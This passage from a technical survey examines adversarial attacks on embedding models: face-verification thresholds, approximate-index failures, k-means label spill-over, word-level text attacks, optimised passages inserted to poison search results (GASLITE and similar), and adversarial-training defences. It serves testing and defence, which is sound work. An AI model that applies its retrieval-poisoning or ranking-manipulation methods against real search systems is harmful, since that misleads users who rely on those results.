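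False matches were easier to cause because the pairs of strangers started closer to the threshold, which was a cosine of 0.227, or an angle of 77 degrees. The average cosine was −0.009 for strangers and 0.607 for photographs of the same person, or about 91 and 53 degrees. A typical stranger's vector therefore has to turn about 14 degrees to be accepted, and a typical vector from the same person about 24 degrees to be rejected.

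The threshold was also lenient. Mahmoudifar set it where false matches and false rejections were equally common on clean validation pairs, and on the test pairs the system accepted 8.3% of strangers without any attack. At a threshold that accepted only 1% of strangers, it would still have accepted 82.1% of genuine pairs. A stricter threshold should make false matches harder to cause, but Mahmoudifar did not test the attacks at that setting.

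The attacks altered the cropped and aligned face that goes into the encoder. An attacker who submits a whole photograph needs a perturbation that still works after face detection, cropping and resizing, so the rates apply to the encoder and threshold, not to the complete login system.

Mahmoudifar then tested whether simple image processing would remove the perturbation. The table shows the share of the 400 pairs classified correctly at a budget of 0.010.

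| Processing before the encoder | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 99.5% | 59.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.0% | 55.5% |
| Reduction to 4-bit colour | 99.0% | 51.8% |
| Median filter | 99.75% | 50.8% |

JPEG compression helped most, but the attack still succeeded on about 40% of pairs. The figures combine both types of error, so they don't show how many false matches the compression prevented. As in the grey-level test by Hummel and colleagues, the attack did not account for the processing. Zhang and colleagues built JPEG compression, blur and other common transformations into a hub attack, and the hub still came first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind. The transformations also reduced search accuracy on clean images.

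**Duplicate detection.** A duplicate detector compares each upload with many stored references. A larger collection helps an attacker who wants any false match, because they can target whichever reference is easiest to reach. Storing cropped and resized copies of a picture makes evasion harder, because the upload's similarity to every stored version has to fall below the threshold. Both effects follow from the decision rule, but the face-pair rates don't measure how large they would be.

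**Cached answers.** Some question-answering systems store earlier questions with their answers and reuse an answer when a new question is similar enough. A false match gives the user the answer to a different question, while a false non-match only makes the system spend time computing a new answer. An attacker could plausibly plant a question that matches many others, but the hub results are weak evidence for this. A hub only has to be more similar to a query than its competitors are, and the ImageBind hub managed that with an average cosine of 0.392, which a cache with a threshold of 0.8 would reject.

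### What an approximate index adds

An approximate index can miss the true nearest neighbour even when the perturbation barely moves the query's vector. How this happens depends on the type of index.

An index with inverted lists divides the vectors into cells and searches only the cells whose centres are closest to the query. Suppose exact search keeps the same top result until the query turns 5 degrees, but the query is only 1 degree from the boundary beyond which the index stops searching that result's cell. A perturbation that turns the query 2 degrees toward that boundary then makes the index miss the result. An attacker who knows the cell centres could aim for the boundary by minimising the margin between the query's similarities to two centres.

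Hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) indexes link each stored vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at a fixed entry point and follows links to vectors closer to the query until it finds no closer one. It can miss the true nearest neighbour if no link leads there from where it stops. Keeping more candidates during the search makes this less likely but takes longer. A small change to the query could plausibly send the search along a different path, but how often this changes a result depends on the graph and its settings, so a tester has to measure it.

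Locality-sensitive hashing gives each vector several short codes, chosen so that similar vectors often share one, and compares a query only with stored vectors that share at least one of its codes. Its usual guarantee is that the random choice of codes will probably work for any fixed query, but an attacker can choose queries after the system has made that choice. Under mild assumptions about the stored points, Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, prove that an attacker who adapts each query to earlier results can find one on which the search fails, and do so exponentially faster than by random sampling.

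Hamming space consists of strings of bits, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ. Suppose an index stores 256-bit strings in ten tables, and each table's code is 16 of those bits, chosen at random. If a query differs from its neighbour in ten random positions, the search misses the neighbour in all ten tables about once in 1,800 tries. An attacker who has worked out which bits each table uses can make the search miss the neighbour every time by flipping one bit from each table's code, at most ten bits in total.

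The proof by Kapralov and colleagues applies to the bit strings, not to the pictures or texts they encode. To use it against an image search, an attacker would also have to find a picture that the encoder turns into the right string, which may be impossible if only small changes to the pixels are allowed.

An approximate index can also weaken an attack. With inverted lists, a hub is stored in one cell, and searches that don't open that cell miss it. The counts on MS COCO come from comparing each caption with every image, so they don't show how many searches would return the same hub through an approximate index.

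A tester can find the failures that the index caused by counting the perturbed queries for which exact search still returns the original neighbour but approximate search doesn't. The same count on clean queries shows how much of this disagreement existed before the attack.

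## Testing whether clusters survive small perturbations

Clustering algorithms group embeddings without using labels. In k-means, a widely used method, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centroids that minimize the sum of squared distances from each vector to its nearest centroid. Each centroid is the average of the vectors in its cluster.

If a photo service keeps its centroids fixed and assigns each new picture to the nearest one, perturbing a picture can change only that picture's cluster assignment. But recomputing the clustering with the perturbed picture included can move the centroids, so unaltered pictures can change cluster too.

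### Fixed centroids

Let z be the picture's vector, c_a its current centroid and c_b a rival. The margin is the difference between the two squared distances:

m = ‖z − c_b‖² − ‖z − c_a‖² = 2z · (c_a − c_b) + ‖c_b‖² − ‖c_a‖²

The earlier formula for stored vectors of any length gives the distance to the boundary, where m is zero, with centroids replacing the stored vectors. The formula has to allow for any length because averaging different unit vectors gives a shorter vector. For example, two unit vectors 120 degrees apart average to a vector of length 0.5. The nearest centroid by Euclidean distance may therefore differ from the one with the highest cosine similarity, so the attack has to use the same measure as the system.

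The gradient of m with respect to z is 2(c_a − c_b), which is never zero for distinct centroids, so FGM can normally start from the clean image. With a few dozen clusters, it is practical to try every rival centroid.

*Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) runs PGD on a weighted version of this margin. The system it attacks uses k-means to assign computing jobs to virtual machines, and the attacker disguises demanding jobs as lighter ones. The loss is the squared distance to the target centroid minus a weight times the squared distance to the job's own centroid. A weight of 1 gives the margin above. The attack changes five workload figures directly, with no encoder in between, so its results are weak evidence about embeddings. But the system later re-clusters old and new jobs together, so a job that crosses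 a fixed boundary can also move the centroids.

### How one moved point changes the labels of others

Suppose we split six points on a line, at 0, 2, 10, 12, 20 and 21, into two clusters. The best clustering has the smallest total squared distance from the points to their centroids. In one dimension, it always cuts the line at a single place, so we can check every cut.

| Cut between | Cost, original points | Cost after moving 21 to 23 |
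|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 | **94.75** | 118.75 |
| 10 and 12 | 104.67 | 120.67 |
| 12 and 20 | 104.50 | **108.50** |

The two remaining cuts give a sum of squared distances of at least 244, both before and after the move. Before the move, the best clustering is {0, 2} and {10, 12, 20, 21}, with centroids at 1 and 15.75. After the point at 21 moves to 23, it is {0, 2, 10, 12} and {20, 23}, with centroids at 6 and 21.5. The points at 10 and 12 changed cluster although they did not move, while the moved point stayed with its neighbour at 20.

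With the original centroids fixed, the same move would have changed nothing. The boundary was at 8.375, and the point moved away from it.

The switch happens as soon as the last point passes 22, but a program that restarts from the old centroids won't reach the new clustering. The right-hand centroid moves to 16.25 and the boundary to 8.625, the point at 10 stays in the right-hand cluster, and the program stops with a sum of squared distances of 118.75. A tester should therefore run k-means from many random starts on both the clean and perturbed data, using the same procedure for each, and keep the result with the lowest sum. Re-clustering the clean data with new random starts shows how many labels change without an attack.

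Spill-over is harder to cause in a large cluster because, while memberships stay the same, moving one of n vectors by v moves the centroid by v/n. If an attacker moves ten vectors in a cluster of 1,000 by 0.5 each in the same direction, the centroid moves by 0.005. The attacker can try to make a specific untouched picture change cluster by minimising its margin while treating the centroids as functions of the perturbed vectors, then re-clustering to check the result.

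### Measuring the change

Clustering programs number their clusters in an arbitrary order. If the second run in the example labeled {20, 23} cluster 1 and the other group cluster 2, a direct comparison of numbers would count four changed points instead of two. If the clusters stayed the same but their numbers swapped, it would count all six. Before counting changes, the tester has to pair old and new clusters one to one so that as many points as possible agree. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently for many clusters.

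With fixed centroids, cluster names mean the same thing before and after the perturbation, and matching them again can hide an attack. If a perturbation moves every picture in cluster 1 to cluster 2 and every picture in cluster 2 to cluster 1, all of those decisions have changed, but matching the names again reduces the count of changed decisions to zero.

Two common measures need no names. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of points that are together in both clusterings and corrects for chance:

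ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

Here S is the number of pairs together in both, A and B are the numbers together before and after, and E = AB divided by the number of all pairs. Normalised mutual information (NMI), in the form that Ke (2025) uses in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, is

NMI = 2I / (H₁ + H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two clusterings, which measure how uncertain a random point's cluster is. The term I measures how much knowing a point's cluster in one clustering reduces uncertainty about its cluster in the other. Both similarity measures equal 1 for identical groupings.

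| Measure | Calculation for the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share reassigned after matching names | 2 / 6 | 33% |
| Share of untouched points that changed | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| ARI | (3 − 3.27) / (7 − 3.27) | −0.07 |
| NMI | 2 × 0.174 / (0.637 + 0.637) | 0.27 |

Two thirds of the points kept their cluster, but the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is slightly below zero, the value expected by chance. So neither the ARI nor the normalized mutual information (NMI) can be read as the percentage of points that kept their cluster. Only the share of unperturbed points that changed cluster isolates the attack's effect on points the attacker didn't move. That share should be reported with the number of points the attacker did move.

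Published tests usually compute ARI and NMI between the clusters and the true classes before and after the attack. The drop in these scores measures lost quality, but it may not show that the clusters changed if both clusterings match the true classes equally poorly.

### A trained noise generator against deep clustering

Deep clustering models are networks trained to output, for each image, a probability for every cluster. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, attacked six of them. The models stay frozen after training, so the cluster boundaries are fixed during the test.

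The attack uses a generative adversarial network instead of PGD. One network, the generator, produces a perturbation for each image, while a second learns to distinguish altered images from originals, which pushes the generator towards realistic ones. The generator is trained to move the cluster probabilities as far as possible from their original values, within a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm. The attacker knows the dataset and can query the model for its probabilities, but doesn't know which model it is.

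The table gives scores against the true classes on CIFAR-10, before and after the attack. Accuracy is the share of images in the right class after matching clusters to classes.

| Model | NMI | ARI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.70 → 0.01 | 0.64 → 0.00 | 0.79 → 0.10 |
| MiCE | 0.73 → 0.20 | 0.69 → 0.12 | 0.83 → 0.44 |
| NNM | 0.75 → 0.30 | 0.71 → 0.09 | 0.84 → 0.41 |
| SCAN | 0.71 → 0.27 | 0.66 → 0.06 | 0.82 → 0.48 |
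| SPICE | 0.85 → 0.23 | 0.84 → 0.10 | 0.92 → 0.36 |
| RUC, trained to resist attack | 0.83 → 0.26 | 0.81 → 0.08 | 0.90 → 0.33 |

Chhabra and colleagues don't report how many images changed cluster, but the drop in accuracy gives a minimum. SPICE's accuracy fell by 56 points, so at least 56% of images must have changed cluster.

Most of the altered images ended up in a few clusters. SPICE put most of the altered images from STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, into its cat cluster, and its accuracy on STL-10 fell from 0.94 to 0.16. CC's scores on CIFAR-10 match those of a model that puts every image into one cluster, which would be right for a tenth of the images because the ten classes are the same size. One generator makes all the perturbations, so it may have learned a single pattern that pushes most images the same way. PGD works on each image separately and might scatter them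 more. NMI and ARI don't show whether the images gathered in a few clusters or scattered across many, so a tester should also report the size of the largest cluster before and after the attack.

Training the attack's generator took between 2,150 and 11,360 queries. Chhabra and colleagues call this minimal, but each query was a batch of 256 images, so the total was about 550,000 to 2.9 million images. Once trained, the generator needs no further queries.

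They also tried the attack on Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs by person. They trained the generator on their own CC model and uploaded 280 altered faces of 28 people. NMI fell from about 0.97 to 0.62. Random grouping into 28 clusters would score about 0.37, so the service still recovered part of the correct grouping. Every face in the altered set was perturbed, so the test could not measure whether perturbing some faces changes how the service groups the others.

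### Later tests on embeddings

Ke tested encoders trained so that distance reflects similarity, then clustered their vectors. The attacker can alter both items in a comparison, as in the same-or-different tests of Huai and colleagues. The attack was PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for an undefended MobileNetV2 encoder and, for comparison, the NMI calculated for random grouping into equal-sized clusters, with as many clusters as classes.

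| Test images | Images / classes | NMI, clean | NMI, attacked | NMI, random grouping | Recall@1, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200, birds | 3,089 / 100 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 53.3% → 7.2% |
| CARS196, cars | 8,131 / 98 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 51.4% → 5.5% |
| In-Shop, clothing | 14,218 / 3,986 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 61.0% → 16.3% |

The attack seems to have removed nearly all the useful grouping of the clothing images, as it did for the birds. The attacked NMI makes the clothing result look robust, but with fewer than four images per class, even random groups score about 0.85, or slightly less if their sizes are uneven. ARI corrects for this effect, so it's the safer measure when clusters are small.

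*VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng et al., 2026), the largest recent comparison, found milder damage. It tested 17 clustering methods on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of images from 15 datasets. The study fitted each method on clean images, then applied it to test images altered by an existing attack, AnyAttack, with a budget of 8/255. Among the nine methods that used only the images, the best average scores after the attack were an NMI of 0.565 and an ARI of 0.322. On clean images, plain k-means averaged 0.737 and 0.500.

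Eight other methods also used words to guide the grouping. After the attack, six of these matched or beat the best image-only scores on at least two of three measures, mostly because they had scored higher before it. Their relative losses were about as large as those of the image-only methods.

These figures probably understate how fragile the clusters are. Hu and colleagues did not run PGD, and the push-away attack described earlier broke caption search on a related CLIP encoder at only 2/255. Their results may also mix fixed and recomputed clusters, because it is unclear how the four classical methods, including k-means, labelled the perturbed images. Hu and colleagues excluded these four from a separate test because they consider them unable to label new images.

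### An abrupt change in one feature

Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, studied recomputed clusters directly. They used convex clustering, which gives every point x_i its own representative y_i and minimises

½ Σ ‖y_i − x_i‖² + γ Σ w_ij ‖y_i − y_j‖

The first sum keeps representatives near their points, and the second sum, taken over all pairs, pulls them together. Points whose representatives coincide form a cluster. This problem has a single solution, so a changed label can't come from a random start, as it can in k-means.

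One experiment took a single feature of 100 flowers from the Iris dataset and shifted five of the values by the same amount. No cluster label changed for shifts between −1.15 and 4.30. At 4.30, six labels changed. Since only five points had been shifted, at least one of those labels belonged to a point that had not moved.

The number of changed labels then rose in steps, but between shifts of −6 and −8 it peaked and then dropped to 40. A larger shift can therefore leave more of the original grouping intact. A test at 4.2 alone would have given no sign that the clusters were about to change.

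Zheng and Li also examined a measure that counts the pairs of points that start or stop sharing a cluster. If s of n points move from one of two clusters to the other, the count is 2s(n − s), with each pair counted in both orders. Six changed labels out of 100 give 1,128, the value they observed. They consider it a flaw that the count can stay the same when more points move. For example, with one cluster of four points and another of one, moving either two or three points from the larger cluster to the smaller gives 12. But once the cluster names are matched before and after the move, only two of the five points have changed cluster in either case, so the equal counts are reasonable.

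The test used no encoder, and the attacker could only move one feature up or down. Its wide safe range therefore doesn't carry over to embeddings, where an attacker can search hundreds of dimensions for the smallest change that alters the clustering. The size of the shifts is also hard to interpret. The test used petal width, the fourth feature in the Iris dataset, which spans only 2.4 cm, so the data were probably on another scale. According to the paper, the shifts stayed within roughly 30% of the feature's range. The largest budget on this dataset was 7, so 4.30 would be less than a fifth of that range.

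## Text encoders: perturbing word vectors and changing words

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel value by one small step. Changing a single letter looks minor to a reader but may make the encoder split the word into different fragments and look up entirely different vectors. Replacing a word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it. A tester can therefore either perturb the word vectors, which usually gives vectors that match no real sentence, or change the words themselves, which needs a different kind of perturbation budget.

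### The fast gradient method on word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used FGM on word vectors to train text classifiers. They concatenated the word vectors of each text and took a single L2 step of length ε along the loss gradient. The whole text shares this budget, so the words with the largest gradients move furthest.

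They rescale the word vectors before perturbing them, so that each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training text. Otherwise, the network could make a perturbation of size ε harmless by learning very long vectors.

The rescaling also makes ε easier to interpret. On IMDB film reviews, each word vector had 256 coordinates and the average review had 239 words, so a typical word vector has a length of √256 = 16 and a typical review vector has a length of √(239 × 256) ≈ 247. Miyato and colleagues compared their training methods at ε = 5, about 2% of 247. Spread evenly, this budget moves each word vector by about 0.32, while two words drawn at random from the reviews are typically about 23 apart. Related words are closer, but a step of 0.32 will rarely reach one. Rounding each perturbed vector to the nearest word would therefore usually restore the original text, just as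 saving an image in 8 bits erases very small pixel changes.

An attacker presumably can't access the word vectors, so Miyato and colleagues propose the method only to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence. One version, virtual adversarial training, lowered the error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%. Its perturbations push the classifier's output probabilities away from their clean values and, like the push-away attack on images, need a small random offset to get a usable gradient.

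Suppose FGM on the word vectors changes the nearest neighbour for 40% of queries at a 2% budget. That rate measures local sensitivity, which is useful for comparing two training runs of the same model, but it doesn't measure what a user could achieve by typing. A low rate wouldn't show that the encoder is robust to changed words, because replacing a word usually moves its vector much further than the budget allows. Inserting a word also shifts every later word by one position, which perturbing the existing vectors can't reproduce.

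### From vectors back to words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, made these perturbations easier to interpret by letting each word vector move only toward other existing words. To save time, they considered only the ten or so nearest words. The direction with the largest weight leads to the replacement that would raise the loss most, according to the gradient.

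The perturbed vector is usually a mixture of several directions, and it remains far from the vector of any replacement word. To measure the effect of a replacement, a tester still has to change the text and run the encoder again. Replacing a word with one of its nearest neighbours may also change the meaning. When Miyato and colleagues trained a classifier without adversarial perturbations, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" because both words fit the same sentences.

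Training on perturbed word vectors can still help against changes to real text. *RobustEmbed* (Rafiei Asl, Blanco and Takabi, 2023) trained a BERT sentence encoder with a mixture of FGSM and PGD perturbations. The perturbations made the encoder embed each sentence as if it were a different one, and training pulled the clean and perturbed embeddings back together.

They then fine-tuned the encoder on seven classification and inference tasks and attacked it with five existing methods that alter the text itself. The strongest, BERTAttack, succeeded 39.62% of the time on average, compared with 75.51% against SimCSE, an encoder trained without these perturbations. On two sentence-similarity datasets, its success rate fell from 32.23% to 13.09%. Rafiei Asl and colleagues did not test search, and none of the attacks was designed to defeat their training method. Their results suggest that sensitivity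 to word-vector perturbations is related to sensitivity to real edits, but don't provide a way to convert one rate into the other.

### Choosing real words and limiting the changes

Gradients can also help a tester choose real replacement words. The gradient at a word's position gives a linear estimate of how much each possible replacement would raise the objective. The tester shortlists the replacements with the highest estimates, then runs the encoder on the altered texts to find the best one. Running the encoder is necessary because replacing a word moves its vector a long way, and the linear estimate may be wrong at that distance. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, trace this approach to an earlier method called HotFlip and use a more elaborate version of it.

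The tester should measure an attack's success on the finished text. Some attacks optimise a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that the encoder reads. When the attack turns these tokens into text, the encoder may split that text differently and produce a different vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason an earlier attack sometimes did worse than repeating the query.

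Three kinds of limit commonly replace ε.

| Limit | What it is meant to control | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number or share of words changed | The amount of editing | One word can reverse the meaning |
| Similarity to the original, measured by a second encoder | Change in meaning | The second encoder may miss the same changes, and one word barely affects the score of a long text |
| Fluency, often measured by how predictable a language model finds the text | How noticeable the edit is | A fluent text can mean something else |

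A report should state whether every altered text had to meet the limit or only the average did. A set of texts with an average similarity of 0.97 can include some whose meaning has changed completely.

A one-word limit does have an advantage over ε, because a tester can try every change. The average passage in MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages for testing search systems, has 56 words. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 1.7 million ways to replace one word in a passage of that length. A tester can practically check them all for a few passages and get an exact answer. Replacing two words gives more than a trillion combinations.

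### One word in a ranked document

In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how much a single word could raise a passage in search results. They attacked rankers based on BERT and monoT5, which aren't embedding models because they read the query and the passage together and return a score. For each of 97 queries, a keyword search retrieved 100 MS MARCO passages for the ranker to sort. The attack then inserted or substituted one word close to the query's overall meaning.

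Two versions used simple rules and needed no access to the ranker. A third used gradients to shortlist 20 positions for the word and kept the best. The table gives the share of attacks that raised the passage's rank.

| Ranker and query set | Simple insertion | Simple substitution | Gradient-guided insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | 56.6% | 38.1% | 91.0% |
| BERT, 2020 | 44.2% | 30.9% | 87.1% |
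| monoT5, 2019 | 57.5% | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| monoT5, 2020 | 50.2% | 45.5% | 59.5% |

The average similarity between the original and altered passages was between 0.96 and 0.98. Karmakar and colleagues conclude that even success rates of around 50%, at over 97% similarity, can pose practical risks. The simple versions succeeded about that often, but the gradient-guided attack succeeded much more often on BERT.

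However, any rise in rank counts as a success, even from 60th place to 59th. The average gain was between 2 and 13 places, and passages ranked roughly 40th to 80th were the easiest to move. Someone reading the first page of results would therefore miss many of these successes. They could still matter if a later stage of the search examined only the top 50 passages.

A rate near 50% is also hard to interpret without a control. If an arbitrary inserted word were as likely to raise a passage's score as to lower it, up to half of the insertions would count as successes. The study doesn't report a test with random words. For the gradient-guided version, a fair control would also have to try 20 positions and keep the best.

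Changing more tokens raised the success rate on BERT but not always on monoT5. Against BERT, PRADA, an older attack that changes several words, altered 12% to 14% of the tokens and succeeded about 97% of the time, but it reduced the average similarity to about 0.86. On monoT5 with the 2020 queries, PRADA and the gradient-guided insertion both succeeded about 60% of the time, although PRADA changed three times as many tokens.

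### Passages written to be found

An attacker may be able to add documents to a collection instead of altering existing ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE attack adds passages that begin with the attacker's message and end with 100 tokens of optimised text. It uses the encoder's gradients but doesn't need to read the collection. They tested it on nine encoders with the MS MARCO passages.

| What the attacker knows | Passages added | Queries used for the test | Queries with an added passage in the top ten |
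|---|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | The same query, for 50 queries | 100%, always in first place |
| Sample queries on one topic | 10 | Unseen queries on that topic | Over 50% on average for six of the nine encoders |
| 25,000 queries on all subjects | 100 | About 7,000 unseen queries | 5% to 20% for most encoders |

Unoptimised copies of the message never reached the top ten in the single-query test. The attack became harder as the queries became more varied, for the same reason that an image hub is retrieved in fewer searches when the queries are spread out.

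Some encoders were also much easier to attack than others. Those that rank by dot product were generally more vulnerable, because a very long vector can score highly for many queries. With Contriever, one of these encoders, a single passage reached the top ten for every unseen query on the chosen topic. Among encoders that use cosine similarity, the attack tended to work better on those that give even unrelated texts a high similarity. Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a correlation and leave the cause to later work.

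They also tested a filter that rejected any passage less fluent than the least fluent genuine one. It caught the original GASLITE passages, but versions optimised for fluency kept most of their success. The filter was lenient because its threshold had to let every genuine passage through. A stricter one might catch more attacks but would also remove some genuine passages.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker needs only the vectors an encoder returns, not its gradients. Their attack places a short optimised prefix before the attacker's text. They report near-perfect retrieval across 11 datasets and 8 embedding models, but they tested only 18 of the 88 possible pairs. They used one encoder for all 11 datasets and compared all eight encoders only on FiQA, a dataset of financial questions.

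For each dataset, Chang and colleagues chose 100 queries and added one text written for each query. Their Recall@5 is the share of queries for which the attacker's text reached the top five results, so a high value means that the attack worked. With prefixes of five to ten tokens, the added text reached the top five almost every time on seven datasets. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it typically took about 15 tokens for Recall@5 to exceed 80%.

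The size of the collection made no visible difference. As with image hubs, the attack seemed to be harder when genuine documents already matched the query closely. On a medical collection where every attack succeeded, the fifth-best genuine document had an average cosine of about 0.64 with the query, or an angle of 50 degrees. For the MS MARCO queries where the attack failed, the average was 0.82, or 35 degrees.

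Prefixes that worked on one encoder didn't always work on another. Those made for the smallest Qwen3 encoder worked on OpenAI's encoder only 10% of the time, while those made for OpenAI's encoder had an average success rate of 74% across the eight encoders. The attack is most dangerous when the attacker knows or can guess which encoder the system uses.

These rates aren't comparable with PGD rates on images, because PGD changes an existing item by no more than ε, while an inserted passage has no original to compare it with. GASLITE's optimised text alone is 100 tokens long, while a whole MS MARCO passage averages 56 words. The query's vector also stays the same. An honest new passage that answers the question well can take first place too, and that wouldn't mean the encoder is fragile. GASLITE's 100% shows how closely a freely written text can match a known query, whereas the 99% failure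 rate in the CLIP caption test shows the effect of a tightly limited change to an image.

### Rewording without an attacker

Most users who reword a query aren't trying to break the search. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) tested 16 embedding models on texts that a language model had reworded, shortened, lengthened or translated. The benchmark has 32 datasets, 19 in English and 13 multilingual. It uses eight kinds of change and averages three runs of each, without searching for the most damaging version.

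Average scores fell by 8.4 points on the English datasets and by about 2 points on the multilingual ones. Much of the English drop came from translation, which is an unfair test of a model meant only for English. Without the translation tests, scores fell by 4.6 points on the English datasets and 2.7 on the multilingual ones. The model rankings also changed, with NV-Embed-v2 falling from first place on the original English texts to fourth on the changed ones. Larger models scored higher, but in the three model families tested, their scores generally fell about as much as those of smaller models.

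Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning. Human raters gave the altered texts an average of 4.09 out of 5 for making the intended change while preserving the meaning. In a separate check, paraphrasing changed people's ratings of how similar pairs of sentences were by an average of 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Frank and Afli found only a weak link between the quality of most changes and how far the embeddings moved, so poor rewording is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

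HTEB measures average-case sensitivity, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a tester has 100 acceptable rewordings of each of 1,000 queries, and 5% of all these rewordings change the top result. If every query has five rewordings that change its result, an attacker who tries all 100 succeeds on every query. If instead every rewording changes the result for 50 queries and none does for the other 950, the attacker succeeds on only 5% of queries. The average is 5% in both cases, so the attacker's success rate can't be worked out from it.

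HTEB's drops are also net losses in task scores, so they don't measure change rates. For a basic check, Frank and Afli recommend paraphrasing plus either lengthening or shortening, whichever suits the system's expected use. A tester who also records the top result before and after each change can calculate the neighbour-change rate from the same runs.

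## Making the encoder harder to move, and testing whether it worked

The usual remedy for an encoder whose embeddings move too easily is adversarial training, which attacks the encoder as it learns and adjusts its weights to withstand the attack. For embeddings, one round works as follows.

1. Run a short attack on a batch of training images, usually of one to ten gradient steps, to get a perturbed copy of each image within the budget.
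2. Compute a loss from the perturbed copies. It can penalise displacement, rising as a copy moves away from its clean vector. It can also penalise wrong ranking, rising when a copy lies closer to an item of another class than to one of its own.
3. Change the encoder's weights slightly to reduce the loss.
4. Attack the next batch using the new weights, because perturbations that fooled the old ones may no longer do any harm.

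Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, describe both kinds of loss. The displacement version adds one term to the ordinary training loss L, with a weight λ:

L(x) + λ max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The ranking version is harder to set up. A classifier's loss depends on one image and its label, but a ranking loss compares two or three images, so the trainer must choose which to perturb. Panum and colleagues perturb only the matching image, because non-matching images that come too close can make training unstable.

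### Why training can collapse

The triplet loss takes a query q, a matching item p and a non-matching item n, and asks for a gap of at least β between their distances:

[β + d(q, p) − d(q, n)]₊

Suppose β is 0.2 and an attack moves the items until d(q, p) is 1.2 and d(q, n) is 0.4. The loss is then 1.0. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has a loss of 0.2, because both distances are zero, and no perturbation can raise it. If the attack is strong enough, training can therefore reduce the loss by making the encoder useless. Zhou and colleagues saw this collapse when they applied ordinary adversarial training directly to ranking, and they attribute it to training examples that were too hard.

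A collapsed encoder maps every input to the same vector, so attacks can't move its outputs and all stored items tie for nearest neighbour. If the search breaks ties by a fixed identifier, it returns the same item before and after every attack. The neighbour-change rate is then 0%, which could be mistaken for robustness, but low recall on clean queries reveals the problem.

Their first solution, the embedding-shifted triplet defence, moves the embedding of each of the three images as far as possible from its clean position, in any direction. Some of the resulting triplets are harder than the originals and some are easier, so training doesn't collapse. But training is slow, because the encoder learns nothing from the easy triplets, and a displaced vector may land near the wrong class, where the loss pulls it the wrong way.

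Their second solution, the anti-collapse triplet defence, leaves the query clean and pulls the matching and non-matching items towards each other. Training then has to separate them again. If the attack makes the two vectors meet, their distances from the query are equal and the loss is β. A collapsed encoder has the same loss, so collapsing would not lower it.

The table gives recall@1 for both defences on photographs of products (Stanford Online Products) and birds (CUB), with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 32 PGD steps. The pull attack moves each query towards the closest item of a wrong class.

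| Images and training | Clean | Push-away attack | Pull attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, undefended | 62.9% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Products, embedding-shifted | 46.0% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Products, anti-collapse | 47.5% | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Birds, undefended | 53.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Birds, embedding-shifted | 8.5% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Birds, anti-collapse | 27.5% | 11.1% | 14.9% |

Both defences greatly reduced clean accuracy. On the birds, the better one halved clean recall and, under the pull attack, hardly outperformed the undefended encoder. Dividing attacked recall by clean recall would hide this, because the ratio rises from 26% to 54% and makes the encoder look twice as robust. A comparison of two encoders should therefore use the share of all queries each gets right under attack.

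Much of the second defence's advantage seems to come from leaving the query clean. When Zhou and colleagues made only that change to the first defence, its average robustness score on the product photographs rose from 31.7 to 47.2 out of 100, close to the anti-collapse version's 50.8.

They also tried adding a direct penalty on displacement. On Fashion-MNIST, at a budget of 77/255, the push-away attack moved the penalized encoder's vectors by an average of only 0.022, compared with 0.450 for the anti-collapse encoder. But the penalized encoder had lower recall@1 under that attack, at 51.4% compared with 58.5%.

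The likely reason is that the penalty packed all the vectors together. After an attack that pulled queries towards randomly chosen images, the average cosine between a query and its target was 0.964. Moving a unit vector by 0.022 can change its cosine with another unit vector by at most 0.022, so if the push-away attack found nearly the largest possible displacement, unrelated images already had a cosine of about 0.94 before any attack. The vectors moved less, but a smaller movement was also enough to change the nearest neighbour.

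### An early result on product search

Panum and colleagues got much higher scores under attack on the same product photographs, with a smaller attack budget. They trained a larger encoder, ResNet50, with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The test attack pushed each image away from its nearest neighbour of the same class, using five PGD steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

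| Images | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
| Birds | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Cars | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |

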